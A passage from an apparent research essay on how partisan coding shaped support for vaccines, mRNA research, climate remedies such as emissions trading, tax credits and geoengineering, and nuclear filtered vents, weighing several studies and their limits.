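If party cues helped to create the gap, cues from Republicans might reduce it. *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (2021), by Sophia Pink and colleagues, reports a March 2021 experiment in which 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans saw an endorsement of the vaccine from leading Republicans, one from leading Democrats, or neutral material. Vaccination intentions in the Republican endorsement group were 5.7% higher than those in the neutral group and 7.0% higher than those in the Democratic endorsement group. The Democratic endorsement made participants less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated.

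*Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele et al., 2021) tested videos on 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Relative to a control group, those who watched Trump endorse the vaccine were 85% more likely to say they would get it than to say they would not. This figure is relative, so it does not mean that the video persuaded anywhere near 85% of viewers, and the sample was small.

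Both experiments measured intentions, but Larsen and colleagues measured vaccinations in a field trial. They used a 27-second advertisement made of news clips, mostly from Fox, in which Trump recommended the vaccine. In October 2021 they spent just under $100,000 showing it on YouTube in 1,014 counties, chosen at random from a group of counties where fewer than half of residents were vaccinated. About 6 million people saw it, many before clips from Fox News.

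The campaign led to an estimated 103 more first doses in the average treated county, or about 104,000 in all, at a cost of roughly $1 each. That would be extremely cheap, but the estimate is imprecise, with a standard 95% interval from about 52 fewer doses per county to 257 more. The result also weakened when the researchers gave larger counties more weight. The advertisement seemed to work in moderately pro-Trump counties but had no clear effect in the most strongly pro-Trump ones. Crowds of Trump's supporters booed when he recommended the vaccine at events in 2021, so by then the vaccine's ideological coding no longer depended on what the party's leader said. The trial also had no comparison advertisement without Trump, so it could not show whether the messenger mattered or whether any well-made advertisement would have done as well.

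Other experiments were less encouraging. In spring 2021 Baxter-King and colleagues tested eight endorsements on 7,249 unvaccinated people, and none, including Trump's, raised intentions to get vaccinated on average. Joe Biden's lowered them by 9.7 points and Barack Obama's by 10.9. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, a trial from April 2021, found only mixed evidence that Trump was especially persuasive to conservatives. Its explanation is that half of adults had already had a dose, leaving a more reluctant group whose views had hardened. The form of the endorsement may also matter, because Baxter-King and colleagues added a line of text naming the endorser, which is easier to dismiss than a video of Trump speaking on a familiar channel.

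Plain information did better in some of their tests. In October 2022 they told vaccinated people who had not had a booster that doctors expected a winter surge and that boosters protect against severe disease. Intentions to get a booster rose by more than 8 points, similarly in both parties. This result fits poorly with the strongest version of identity-protective cognition, in which more evidence drives the two sides further apart. But everyone in that experiment had already accepted one course of vaccine, and similar gains in both parties leave the partisan gap about as wide as before.

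A Republican endorsement probably raised uptake among Republicans a little. Even if all the intentions in Pink's experiment had turned into vaccinations, most of a 29-point gap would have remained.

### Mandates and disputed official claims

Many people who refused the vaccine would reject this account, saying that they objected to being forced and that officials had misled them. In September 2021 Biden announced that large employers would have to require vaccination or regular testing, a rule that the Supreme Court blocked the following January. That July, he had told a television audience that vaccinated people would not catch Covid-19. The Delta variant was already infecting some of them, and within a week the CDC again advised vaccinated people in badly affected areas to wear masks indoors.

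These grievances are real, but they came too late to have started the partisan gap. The gap was already 19 points in November 2020, when Americans could get a vaccine only in a clinical trial and no one was required to get one. The partisan gap in deaths in Ohio and Florida also began before Biden announced the employer rule.

Baxter-King and colleagues tested the effect of requirements directly in June 2021. They asked 10,298 unvaccinated people to imagine an outing and told some that they would need proof of vaccination. Without a requirement, about 20% were willing to get vaccinated and go. A requirement raised that share slightly for restaurants, sports games and trips, but made no difference for concerts. They found no consistent difference between the parties in these effects. However, missing a concert is a much smaller threat than losing a job, and the estimates for two of the four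 activities were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable partisan difference.

A better version of the objection is that some Republicans may have turned against the vaccine because it came from the same officials who had closed their churches and schools. In March 2020, 89% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans approved of cancelling large gatherings, but by the autumn the parties had divided over pandemic rules. Some Republicans could also have expected compulsion before any government announced it. In the survey from May and June 2020, people who thought authorities should be able to make vaccination compulsory were about half as likely to plan on refusing the vaccine rather than getting it. The figure was almost the same among Democrats and Republicans.

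Resentment of this kind is hard to separate from ideological coding, because a person's party affected which restrictions they resented and which officials they distrusted. Fauci's endorsement still raised intentions to get vaccinated across parties in October 2020, which is evidence against a complete break with health officials by then. But in later surveys of unvaccinated Republicans by Larsen and colleagues, the share with a great deal of confidence in their own doctor's advice about the vaccine fell from 35% to 23% between spring and late summer 2021, while the share with as much confidence in Trump's advice stayed at about 40%. Part of that fall must have occurred because Republicans who trusted their doctors were more likely to get vaccinated in the meantime, which removed them from the group surveyed.

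Cost and personal risk are poor explanations for the gap. The vaccine was free, and Republicans were on average older than Democrats, which gave them more reason to want it. According to *Partisan differences in healthcare decision-making* (2026), party predicts Covid-19 vaccination better than education, race or health insurance does. Mandates and overconfident official claims may well have prolonged and spread the resistance, but they do not explain why it was already partisan before the vaccines existed.

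### From one product to a method

Some politicians' opposition to the Covid-19 vaccines grew into opposition to mRNA itself. In 2023 two Idaho legislators proposed making it a crime to give anyone an mRNA vaccine, and similar bills followed in other states.

The largest practical consequence came in August 2025, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth almost $500 million. They included work on influenza as well as Covid-19. The cuts came under President Trump, who had launched Operation Warp Speed in his first term.

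Health secretary Kennedy's stated reason was that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against upper-airway infections and that mutations quickly make them obsolete. Protection against infection did fade, though the vaccines greatly reduced hospitalisation and death. Kennedy also proposed moving money to whole-virus vaccines, an older method with the same mutation problem, so his argument does not explain why mRNA in particular should lose its funding.

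Partisan coding may not have directly caused the decision either. Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines for years as a Democrat, and his personal convictions would probably have led him to much the same decision. Coding more plausibly explains how a vaccine critic could become a Republican president's health secretary. The department also said its other uses of mRNA could continue, so its objection did not extend to every medical use of mRNA.

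Opponents had failed to ban the mRNA method by late 2026. The FDA approved the first mRNA influenza vaccine that August (CIDRAP, *An executive order, a confirmed director, and 20 straight months of measles*, 2026), and many state bills against mRNA products failed without a public vote. *Why mRNA Bans Keep Dying in Committee* (Terrell, 2026), published in the right-wing magazine The New American, attributes this to committee leaders, who can stop a bill without anyone voting against it on the record. The HPV vaccine became more controversial when it reached state legislatures, but committees protected mRNA technology despite its ideological coding, because Republicans could let a ban fail there without publicly opposing it.

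Companies can still sell mRNA vaccines that are close to market, but a vaccine against a virus that has not yet caused an epidemic has few customers and depends more on government money. The cancellation therefore probably hurt future uptake of the method more than current sales.

### From mRNA to older vaccines

None of the established childhood vaccines uses mRNA, and most had been routine for decades before Covid-19. In December 2025 Trump ordered a review comparing the childhood vaccine schedule with those of other rich countries, and the CDC's advisers voted to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn. Early in 2026 the CDC cut the number of immunisations it recommended for all children from 17 to 11, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment* (2026). In March a court suspended the new schedule and appointments to the CDC's vaccine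 advisory committee, according to Groom Law Group's *White House Issues Executive Order on Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026).

Trump tried again on 10 August with an executive order. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) presents the order as giving parents more choice, and recommends that all children be protected against 11 diseases. The order also calls for separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines, which no company makes or has approval to sell in the United States. It gives HHS 90 days, until early November, to develop further proposals. Mosbergen (2026), in *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*, notes that the order also presses states to weaken their own vaccine requirements.

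States decide what schools require, so the order had little immediate force. According to KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), it was unlikely to have a sweeping effect, partly because states were separating their policies from federal advice. By 11 August, 30 states had said they would no longer rely only on the CDC's recommendations. Democrats held 24 governorships, so several of these states must have had Republican governors.

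State legislatures considered more than 400 vaccine measures between August 2025 and July 2026, according to a New York Times count in CIDRAP's *Over 400 state vaccine bills, 9 new laws, 2 fed charters* (2026). Of these, 209 aimed to weaken vaccination rules or trust in vaccines, and nine became law. No state abolished its core school vaccine requirements, although Arizona and New Hampshire came close. A dozen states passed laws to protect childhood vaccine recommendations.

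Florida made the most ambitious attempt to end school vaccine requirements. In September 2025 its surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, announced a plan to end all of them, with the support of the Republican governor, Ron DeSantis. Techdirt's *FL House GOP Roadblocks DeSantis’ Childhood Vaccine Requirements Repeal* (2026) describes how Republicans in the state House of Representatives blocked the repeal. By June 2026 the campaign was "dead for now", according to Sheridan's *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida* (2026). If Republicans had come to see childhood vaccination as a Democratic cause, as many saw the Covid-19 vaccine, the repeal should have passed easily in a legislature they controlled.

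Federal pressure continued into the autumn. In October HHS announced a clinic for people who fall ill after vaccination and proposed paying doctors to report suspected vaccine injuries, according to CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial* (2026). The payments would probably increase the number of reports whether or not vaccines had caused the illnesses, and vaccine opponents could cite the higher number.

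It is too early to tell whether any of this has changed how many children get the older vaccines. Hepatitis B coverage among kindergartners was still high in 2025–26, but most of those children had their doses as infants, around 2020 and 2021. Children born since the schedule dispute began will not start kindergarten until about 2031.

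## Climate change: which remedies survived the party divide in the United States

Childhood vaccines kept most of their legal protection in 2025 and 2026 while mRNA technology lost federal funding, so a partisan dispute over a risk field need not harm all its technical proposals equally. Climate change allows more such comparisons because it has dozens of remedies and its ideological coding is older. In UC Santa Barbara's *Common Ground*, Matthew Burgess of the University of Colorado Boulder says opinion polls showed almost no party divide on climate change until the early 1990s. *Planet or pocketbook?* (Forster, Kunreuther and Weber, 2021) reports that by 2018, 89% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans agreed that humans cause it. Republican politicians still kept supporting some remedies, but they turned against one that their own party had introduced.

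### Emissions trading changes sides

That remedy was emissions trading, or "cap and trade". The government limits the total pollution from a group of companies and issues permits, called allowances, that add up to the limit. A company that pollutes more than its allowances cover must buy extra, and one that pollutes less can sell its spares. Companies that can cut pollution cheaply therefore cut the most, and the others in effect pay them to do so.

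Congress first used emissions trading on a large scale against acid rain, which comes mainly from the sulphur dioxide that coal power stations emit. President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, proposed the trading system and signed it into law in 1990 as part of amendments to the Clean Air Act. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins 2012) describes how it worked. From 1995 it covered the 263 most polluting generating units, and from 2000 nearly every fossil-fuel power station, with a national limit of 8.95 million tons a year. The government gave companies free allowances to emit sulphur dioxide. Monitors measured emissions continuously, and a company paid a fine of $2,000 for every ton its allowances did not cover.

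Sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, even though coal plants generated 25% more electricity. Estimates of the savings from emissions trading, compared with telling each plant what to do, run from 15% to 90%. Railway deregulation accounts for about a third of the early reductions, because it made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana cheaper to ship. Still, later opponents of emissions trading could not easily argue that it had failed.

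Emissions trading began, if anything, as a conservative method. Ronald Reagan's Environmental Protection Agency used it to phase out leaded petrol, while many liberals and environmentalists objected to a market in "rights to pollute". Republicans also proposed it for carbon dioxide. Senator John McCain sponsored a climate bill with Joe Lieberman, a Democrat, which the Senate rejected in October 2003. The bill won 43 votes, according to *Annals of Education*, with six Republicans in favour and 55 senators against. Another Republican, John Warner, sponsored a successor that failed in 2008. McCain, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton all supported carbon dioxide trading as presidential candidates in 2007.

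In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill, written by two Democrats, which would have applied emissions trading to carbon dioxide across the whole economy. The table compares that vote with the votes on the 1990 law.

| Vote | Result | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act Amendments, Senate, 1990 | 89–11 | 91% | 87% |
| Clean Air Act Amendments, House, 1990 | 401–21 | 96% | 87% |
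| Waxman-Markey bill, House, 2009 | 219–212 | 83% | 4% |

Conservative Republicans and some Democrats from coal states attacked the emissions trading proposal as "cap-and-tax", and the Senate abandoned its own version in July 2010. Schmalensee and Stavins argue that conservatives chose to discredit the method instead of debating the risks of climate change or the costs of acting on it, so that emissions trading became "collateral damage" in a wider fight.

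The votes fit that account, but the two measures differed in more than their date. The 1990 amendments covered many kinds of air pollution, so the votes do not measure support for trading alone. The acid rain programme cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion a year, while the Congressional Budget Office put the net cost of Waxman-Markey at about $22 billion in 2020. Obama's first budget had also assumed that the government would auction all the allowances, which made "tax" a fairer description than it would have been in 1990. Some of the opposition was also tied to coal. About one in six House Democrats did not vote for the bill, and in 2010 West Virginia's Democratic governor, Joe Manchin, fired a rifle at a copy of it in a campaign advertisement.

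Cost and party loyalty together explain the vote better than cost alone. If only cost had mattered, Republicans from places with little coal should have been much more willing to vote for the bill than those from coal districts, but hardly any Republicans voted for it. Party loyalty had strengthened since 1990 on nearly every issue, not just emissions trading.

A later case in California distinguishes party opposition from industry opposition more clearly. In 2017 the legislature voted to extend the state's carbon trading system. The state chamber of commerce supported the extension, partly because it expected stricter regulations otherwise. The Republican leader in the Assembly, Chad Mayes, voted for it with a few colleagues. Party activists were furious, and Mayes lost the leadership within weeks. Industry opposition can't explain their anger, because much of industry supported the extension.

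The collapse of the acid rain market had little to do with ideological coding. The George W. Bush administration had tried to tighten the emissions limit through a new trading rule. In July 2008 a federal court threw the rule out because the Clean Air Act did not allow unlimited trading between states, and the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day.

### Light bulbs with and without an environmental label

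Donors and party leaders watch how members of Congress vote, while someone buying a light bulb is under much less pressure. In *Political Ideology Affects Energy-Efficiency Attitudes and Choices*, Gromet, Kunreuther and Larrick (2013) tested whether ideological coding still influenced what people bought.

In an initial survey of 657 American adults, the more conservative people were, the less they favoured investment in energy-efficient technology, mainly because they placed less value on cutting carbon emissions. Liberals and conservatives differed less in how much they valued lower energy bills and reduced dependence on foreign oil.

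In the purchase experiment, 210 other participants each received $2 to spend on a light bulb and could keep the change, according to *Environmental Labels May Discourage Conservatives from Buying Energy-Efficient Products*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. Participants learned that a compact fluorescent bulb lasts 9,000 hours longer than an ordinary incandescent one and cuts energy costs by 75%. Some of the fluorescent bulbs had a sticker reading "Protect The Environment", and the rest had a blank sticker. For some participants the fluorescent bulb cost $1.50 and the incandescent one 50 cents, while for others both cost 50 cents.

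When the fluorescent bulb cost more than the other bulb and had a blank sticker, most liberals and conservatives bought it, at about the same rate. Moderates and conservatives were less likely to buy it when it had the environmental sticker, and only 30% of conservatives bought it then, according to Greentech Media's *Don’t Pitch the Environmental Value of Your Light Bulb to Conservatives*. When the two bulbs cost the same, all but one participant bought the fluorescent bulb, whichever sticker it had.

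Conservatives still chose the better bulb when both cost the same, which limits how strong the coding effect can have been. The message mattered only when the better bulb cost an extra dollar, which gave them a reason to hesitate. A technical proposal that costs more at first and brings its benefits later, as many safety measures do, would be exposed to the same effect.

The sample was small. If Gromet and colleagues divided it evenly, about 50 people saw each combination of price and sticker, and only some of them were conservative. The sticker may also have made buyers suspect that the bulb was dimmer, since people sometimes expect environmentally friendly products to work less well. Liberals might have suspected this too, though.

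Thomas Dietz, Christina Leshko and Aaron McCright titled their commentary in the same journal *Politics shapes individual choices about energy efficiency*. Later evidence supports a more cautious conclusion. Forster and colleagues, including one of the light bulb researchers, tested messages about large home improvements such as insulation. All participants read about the financial benefits. Adding that the work would help limit climate change made liberals more likely to say they would do it and had no effect on conservatives. Adding that it would promote environmental stewardship and energy independence raised interest among both liberals and conservatives.

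In both experiments, the climate or environmental message moved liberals and conservatives apart, but it reduced uptake among conservatives only in the light bulb experiment. In their review of earlier work, Forster and colleagues suggest that an environmental message may put conservatives off when it appears alone but not when it accompanies a financial one. The light bulb experiment doesn't fully fit this explanation, because its participants had also heard about the savings. The results may also differ because Forster and colleagues asked about intentions, while Gromet and colleagues had people spend money.

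### What both parties sponsored in the states

State legislatures have passed far more climate laws than Congress. In *For climate change mitigation, bipartisan politics can work* (2022), Burgess and Renae Marshall analysed 418 state bills to cut emissions that became law between 2015 and 2020, and 450 that failed. They found that Republican-controlled legislatures passed a third of the bills that became law, and that about a third of all the bills had sponsors from both parties.

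Marshall (2021) explains the method in *Advancing Bipartisan Decarbonization Policies*, a thesis that covered slightly fewer bills. She read each bill and recorded whether it expanded the choices open to consumers or businesses, restricted them through penalties or new rules, or did neither. She also noted whether the bill included a financial incentive and how it dealt with environmental justice, meaning the unequal effects of pollution on different communities. A bill counted as bipartisan if it had a sponsor from the other party or passed the lower house unanimously. Of the 356 enacted bills in the thesis, 183 had Democratic sponsors, 46 Republican and 127 both.

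The parties tended to cooperate on solar incentives, voluntary goals for renewable electricity, and programmes that let owners repay the cost of energy improvements through their property tax bills. Usually only Democrats sponsored mandatory renewable electricity standards and emissions limits. One design that passed under Republicans was Georgia's Solar Power Free-Market Finance Act of 2015. It let households and businesses lease solar panels, which earlier restrictions had prevented, and it required nobody to install any.

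A dislike of mandates could produce this pattern without any ideological coding. Marshall's findings on wording look more like a coding effect. Bills that used terms such as "environmental justice" or "marginalized", or that singled out communities by race, passed with bipartisan support less often than bills that did not mention the subject. Bills that directed help to low-income communities showed no clear disadvantage. But the wording was not randomly assigned, and some of the bills with the more academic terms also created new penalties for industry.

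Democrats usually voted for climate bills from either party, while Republicans mostly voted for bills that had at least one Republican sponsor. Enacted bills with only Democratic sponsors often passed narrowly, while those with a Republican sponsor usually passed by large margins. Republicans may have taken the sponsor's party as a cue, or Republican sponsors may have written bills that other Republicans liked.

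The study does not show how much each law reduced emissions. A voluntary goal is easier to pass partly because nobody has to meet it, just as Virginia's HPV vaccine requirement came with an easy opt-out. Marshall also left out laws that set climate policy back and found no failed bills in 16 states, where many introduced bills had no recorded outcome. The comparison between successful and failed designs is therefore rough, despite the large number of bills.

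### Tax credits in the 2025 budget law

The fate of the energy tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act suggests that financial incentives are not generally safe from partisan opposition. Democrats passed the law in 2022 without any Republican votes, though its credits paid people to choose cleaner energy rather than forcing them to. In July 2025 a Republican Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law that treated the credits very differently depending on the technology.

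| Technology | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| New wind and solar farms | Limited the credits to projects that began construction before 5 July 2026 or produce electricity before 2028 |
| Electric cars | Ended the credits for vehicles acquired after 30 September 2025 |
| New nuclear and geothermal plants | Kept full credits for projects that begin construction before 2034 |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept the credit |
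| Carbon capture | Kept the credit and raised it by about 40% for captured carbon that companies reuse |
| Biofuels | Extended the credit by two years, to the end of 2029 |

The 2022 law treated every zero-emission power source the same. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology-Neutral Clean Electricity Tax Credits Under the IRA and the OBBBA* (2026), the 2025 law departed from that principle in two ways. It gave wind and solar earlier deadlines than other sources, and it let fuel cells qualify even if they emit greenhouse gases. How well each technology cuts emissions does not easily explain both changes.

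Saving money explains more, because Republicans wanted to pay for tax cuts and the credits they cut were expensive. The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Perspectives on Electric Vehicle Tax Credits* estimates that ending the electric vehicle credits saves $190 billion over ten years. The agency's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) estimates another $152 billion in savings between 2026 and 2033 from changes to the two clean electricity credits. By comparison, the credit for existing nuclear plants was worth about $25 billion over the same years. These figures are rough, because Congress's tax experts changed their methods between estimates. But saving money does not explain why Congress spent $10.9 billion more on carbon capture or extended support for biofuels.

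Supporters of the cuts also argued that wind and solar no longer needed help and could not supply power in all weathers. The first argument would apply equally to nuclear plants that had been running for decades. The second is a better reason to favour nuclear power, though it does not apply to cars.

Lobbying explains well why some credits survived. Oil companies can pump captured carbon dioxide underground to extract more oil, and farmers in the Midwest sell maize and soybeans to biofuel producers. The law also created a credit for producers of metallurgical coal, which steelmakers use. These industries have long had allies in the Republican Party, and Marshall's thesis shows that oil, gas and electricity companies give mostly to its candidates. The treatment of solar power suggests that local jobs mattered too. Congress set an earlier end date for the credit for making wind turbine parts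 but not for the credit for making solar parts, even as it cut support for the solar farms that would use them.

Lobbying explains the fate of the remedies that lost out less well, because they had local allies too. Texas and Iowa, both Republican, are among the country's largest producers of wind power, and carmakers had announced battery factories across the Republican South. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the energy credits. Most of them then voted for the law, but it also contained large tax cuts, so we can't tell from their votes what they thought of wind or electric cars.

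Congress voted separately on few of the credits. A Senate amendment to keep one of them, for home improvements such as insulation and heat pumps, failed 49 to 51, according to the *Summary of Select Clean Energy Provisions* from Senator Shaheen's office. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so at least two Republicans must have voted for it.

Ideological coding probably explains part of what remains. Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy says in *Assessing the Energy Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* that the cuts fell on measures aimed mainly at climate risks. Nuclear power and biofuels had older reputations as sources of domestic energy. According to S&P Global, Republicans had criticised the electric car credits and emissions rules together as an "EV mandate", although a credit does not require anyone to buy a car. That criticism makes more sense as a reaction to the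 whole Democratic programme for electric cars than to the credit itself. Coding is a weaker explanation for solar, given the factory credits, and for grid batteries, which kept their credit even though they are often built to store solar power.

### Tesla loses Democratic buyers

Tesla's electric cars went from being associated with Democrats to being associated with Republicans in about three years. Democrats were the company's best customers when its chief executive, Elon Musk, bought Twitter in October 2022. Musk gave about $300 million to Republican candidates in the 2024 election and then led the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. In NBC polls, the share of Democrats with a negative view of Musk rose from 28% in August 2021 to 92% in March 2025, while the share of Republicans with a positive view rose from 30% to 75%.

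Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025), in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, estimated how Musk's partisan politics affected Tesla sales. They used monthly registrations of new electric and hybrid cars in each American county from March 2020 to April 2025, along with the Democratic share of the county's vote. They looked for a change in the sales difference between Democratic and Republican counties, because a national decline alone could also have come from Tesla's ageing models and growing competition.

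Before October 2022, purchases of new Teslas were growing faster in Democratic counties than in Republican ones. Gillingham and colleagues use a model to compare an imaginary county where everyone votes Democratic with one where everyone votes Republican. Relative to the Republican county's, the Democratic county's monthly purchases of new Teslas per 10,000 vehicles on the road rose by about 0.15 each month before October 2022 and fell by about 0.05 each month afterward. The researchers attribute this change of about 0.2 a month to Musk's politics, assuming that the earlier trend would otherwise have continued.

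They also made a second estimate that did not need this assumption, comparing Tesla with other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties to account for any general growth in Democrats' taste for such cars. The two methods gave similar results. Tesla lost between 1 million and 1.26 million sales by April 2025, or 67–83% of the number it sold in that period. Almost every lost sale went to another maker's electric or hybrid car.

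Industry analysts doubted these figures, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). Tesla's American sales peaked at about 671,000 in 2023, and the study implies that without Musk's politics they would have averaged roughly a million a year. Gillingham replied that Tesla could have built the extra cars. The comparison between counties is also a problem, because rival makers launched many new electric models after 2022, and these would have drawn the most buyers in places where people already bought electric cars, which are mostly Democratic. Some ordinary competition could therefore look like a political effect in both estimates. The direction of the effect is convincing, because opinion of Musk and sales in Democratic counties turned at about the same time, but the estimates may be too large.

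Republicans did not make up for the lost buyers. Sales in strongly Republican counties continued on roughly their earlier path, and in surveys that Gillingham and colleagues cite, Musk's politics reduced Democrats' interest in a Tesla without increasing Republicans'. Recoding can thus drive away a product's old supporters without attracting new ones. One explanation is that people will reject a product over a single feature they dislike but won't buy it for a single feature they like. Democrats disliked Musk, and many Republicans still disliked electric cars.

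The damage to electric cars in general was smaller than the damage to Tesla, since most of the buyers Tesla lost chose another car with an electric motor, though the data counted ordinary hybrids, which still run on petrol, among these alternatives. Gillingham and colleagues estimate that California would have been on track for its 2026 target of 35% zero-emission new cars if Musk had stayed out of politics.

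### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The best-known proposal is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. It would probably act within a year or two and cost far less than replacing fossil fuels. But the carbon dioxide would stay in the air and keep acidifying the oceans, rainfall might shift in ways that are hard to predict, and temperatures would rise quickly if the spraying stopped.

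Many climate scientists and environmental groups opposed even research into geoengineering. They feared its physical dangers, but also that the prospect of a cheap remedy would weaken support for cutting emissions. A 2015 experiment by Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, tested this second fear with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England. One group read that scientists wanted stricter limits on carbon dioxide, another that scientists wanted more research into geoengineering, and a control group read about an unrelated subject. All then judged the same evidence on climate change.

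In an experiment by Kahan and colleagues, people with opposing cultural outlooks disagreed less about the evidence if they had read about geoengineering. They were also slightly more worried about climate change than the control group, which counts against the fear that the idea makes people complacent. The researchers' explanation resembles solution aversion, since geoengineering suits people who value industry and human ingenuity. The experiment did not test whether the same people would support geoengineering once politicians took sides on it.

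Opposition from environmentalists hindered outdoor experiments. Harvard researchers planned an experiment called SCoPEx, in which a balloon would release up to about two kilograms of particles in the stratosphere and measure how they behaved. In 2021 they proposed a flight in northern Sweden to test the equipment without releasing particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected together with Swedish environmental groups, and the project's advisory committee recommended a delay. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without a flight. That June the city council of Alameda, in a heavily Democratic part of California, stopped a small experiment that sprayed sea salt to study how particles brighten clouds.

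Kahan and colleagues' reasoning implies that conservatives should have been more receptive to geoengineering than liberals. Yet in April 2024 Tennessee's Republican governor signed a ban on releasing substances into the air to change the temperature, the weather or the intensity of sunlight. In June 2025 Florida made such releases a crime punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. The Florida law also requires public airports to report aircraft fitted with weather modification equipment. Louisiana passed a ban the same year.

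Some supporters of these laws confused geoengineering proposals with "chemtrails", the false belief that aircraft already spray the public with harmful chemicals. In a 2016 survey, Dustin Tingley and Gernot Wagner found that about 10% of Americans thought the chemtrails theory was completely true and another 20–30% thought it was somewhat true, with no apparent difference between the parties. Republican legislators took up the subject only later, after the Covid-19 pandemic had increased distrust of scientists and government on the right. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who cancelled the mRNA projects as health secretary, has also promoted claims about chemtrails.

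Republican opponents shared some of environmentalists' reasons, including uncertain side effects and the lack of public consent, so ideological coding cannot explain all of their opposition. The bans mainly close off places where researchers might have tested solar geoengineering. They have not reduced its use, because no one was using it on a scale that could affect the climate.

Florida's ban also covers cloud seeding, a much older technique that adds particles to clouds to produce more rain or snow. Republicans also govern Utah, but the state has funded cloud seeding for decades and greatly increased that funding in 2023. Utah is short of water and Florida usually isn't, so Florida's legislators gave up very little by banning it.

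## Nuclear power: stricter engineering, then closure, then a change of sides

In 2025 Congress kept full tax credits for new nuclear plants, a low-carbon technology that many environmentalists had spent decades trying to shut down. Nuclear power can help limit climate change, but it is also a risk field, because a damaged reactor can release enough radioactive material to force whole towns to evacuate. In several countries people came to associate concern about such accidents with the environmental left. That association probably sped up the adoption of one safety device and later helped to close plants that had it.

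### Why France did not divide

West German opposition to nuclear power started in the conservative countryside. In February 1975 wine-growers around Wyhl, near the French border, occupied the site of a planned reactor, partly because they feared that steam from its cooling towers would harm their vines. Students from Freiburg joined them, and a court halted construction a month later. Bigger protests followed elsewhere, and many of the protesters also marched against nuclear missiles. Some helped to found the Green party in 1980, and it entered the federal parliament three years later. The Social Democrats had supported nuclear power while in government, but in August 1986, four months after the Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine, they called for Germany to give it up within ten years.

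In the United States, the Sierra Club, an environmental group, turned against new reactors in 1974. In 1977, police arrested more than 1,400 protesters at the site of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 brought the movement national attention, and the 1980 Democratic platform promised to retire nuclear plants as other fuels became available. But utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly, so construction would probably have slumped even without partisan opposition.

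France had large protests too, and a demonstrator died at one in 1977, but no major party opposed nuclear power for long. The Gaullist right saw reactors as a way to stop depending on imported oil. The Communist Party and the largest union at the state electricity company also supported them. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt, who compared four countries in 1986, emphasised institutions. The French government could build its reactors with little interference from courts or regions, while West German opponents could delay a plant for years. Germany's proportional voting system also gave the Greens seats that France's two-round system would probably have denied them. François Mitterrand, a Socialist, cancelled one disputed plant in Brittany after becoming president in 1981, but kept most of the programme.

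### Filtered vents in Sweden and Germany

If a reactor core melts, steam and other gases build up in the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, and can eventually burst it. Operators can release the pressure through a vent, but the gas carries radioactive particles. A filtered vent cleans the gas on its way out. *Filtered Containment Venting System*, by Eckardt and Heinrich, describes a Siemens design in which a pipe leads from the containment to a scrubber, where narrow nozzles mix the gas with water that traps most of the particles. The gas then passes through a filter of fine metal fibres. Xenon and other noble gases still escape, but they soon disperse, whereas caesium can make land uninhabitable for decades.

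Sweden fitted the first filtered vent at Barsebäck, a two-reactor plant about 20 kilometres across the water from Copenhagen. In a referendum in March 1980, a year after Three Mile Island, all three options on the ballot involved eventually ending nuclear power. The prime minister, Thorbjörn Fälldin, led the rural, non-socialist Centre Party and had campaigned against reactors, so opposition to nuclear power in Sweden was not confined to the left.

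Engineers had started studying filters a month before the vote, according to FILTRA (1981), the progress report of a joint project by the regulator, the power companies and a reactor manufacturer. *The Filtered Venting System Under Construction at Barsebäck* (Persson, 1985) reports that the government then made a filter a condition of Barsebäck's licence from September 1986. The gas would pass through a tower of gravel, and the system had to hold back 99.9% of the radioactive material in the core, apart from noble gases. According to *Risk analyses of the Ringhals plants*, the government later required vents at other plants and limited how much radioactivity an accident could release.

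In Germany, the federal government's reactor safety advisers recommended filtered vents in December 1986, and plant owners installed them over the following years. The conservative government wanted to keep the reactors running, and it could point to the vents as a visible safety improvement when answering the Greens and Social Democrats. In both countries, people who opposed all reactors probably helped make the existing ones safer.

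The evidence for this is mostly timing, and Chernobyl would have prompted some improvements anyway. France, Switzerland and Finland had also fitted filters by the early 1990s, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on a European research project, so a country could adopt them without a partisan fight over nuclear power. Politics better explains why Barsebäck had its filter before Chernobyl, although Danish fears for Copenhagen may have mattered as much as Swedish voters did.

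The filter did not save the plant. Sweden closed one Barsebäck reactor in 1999 and the other in 2005, both for political reasons.

### Why the United States declined to require filters

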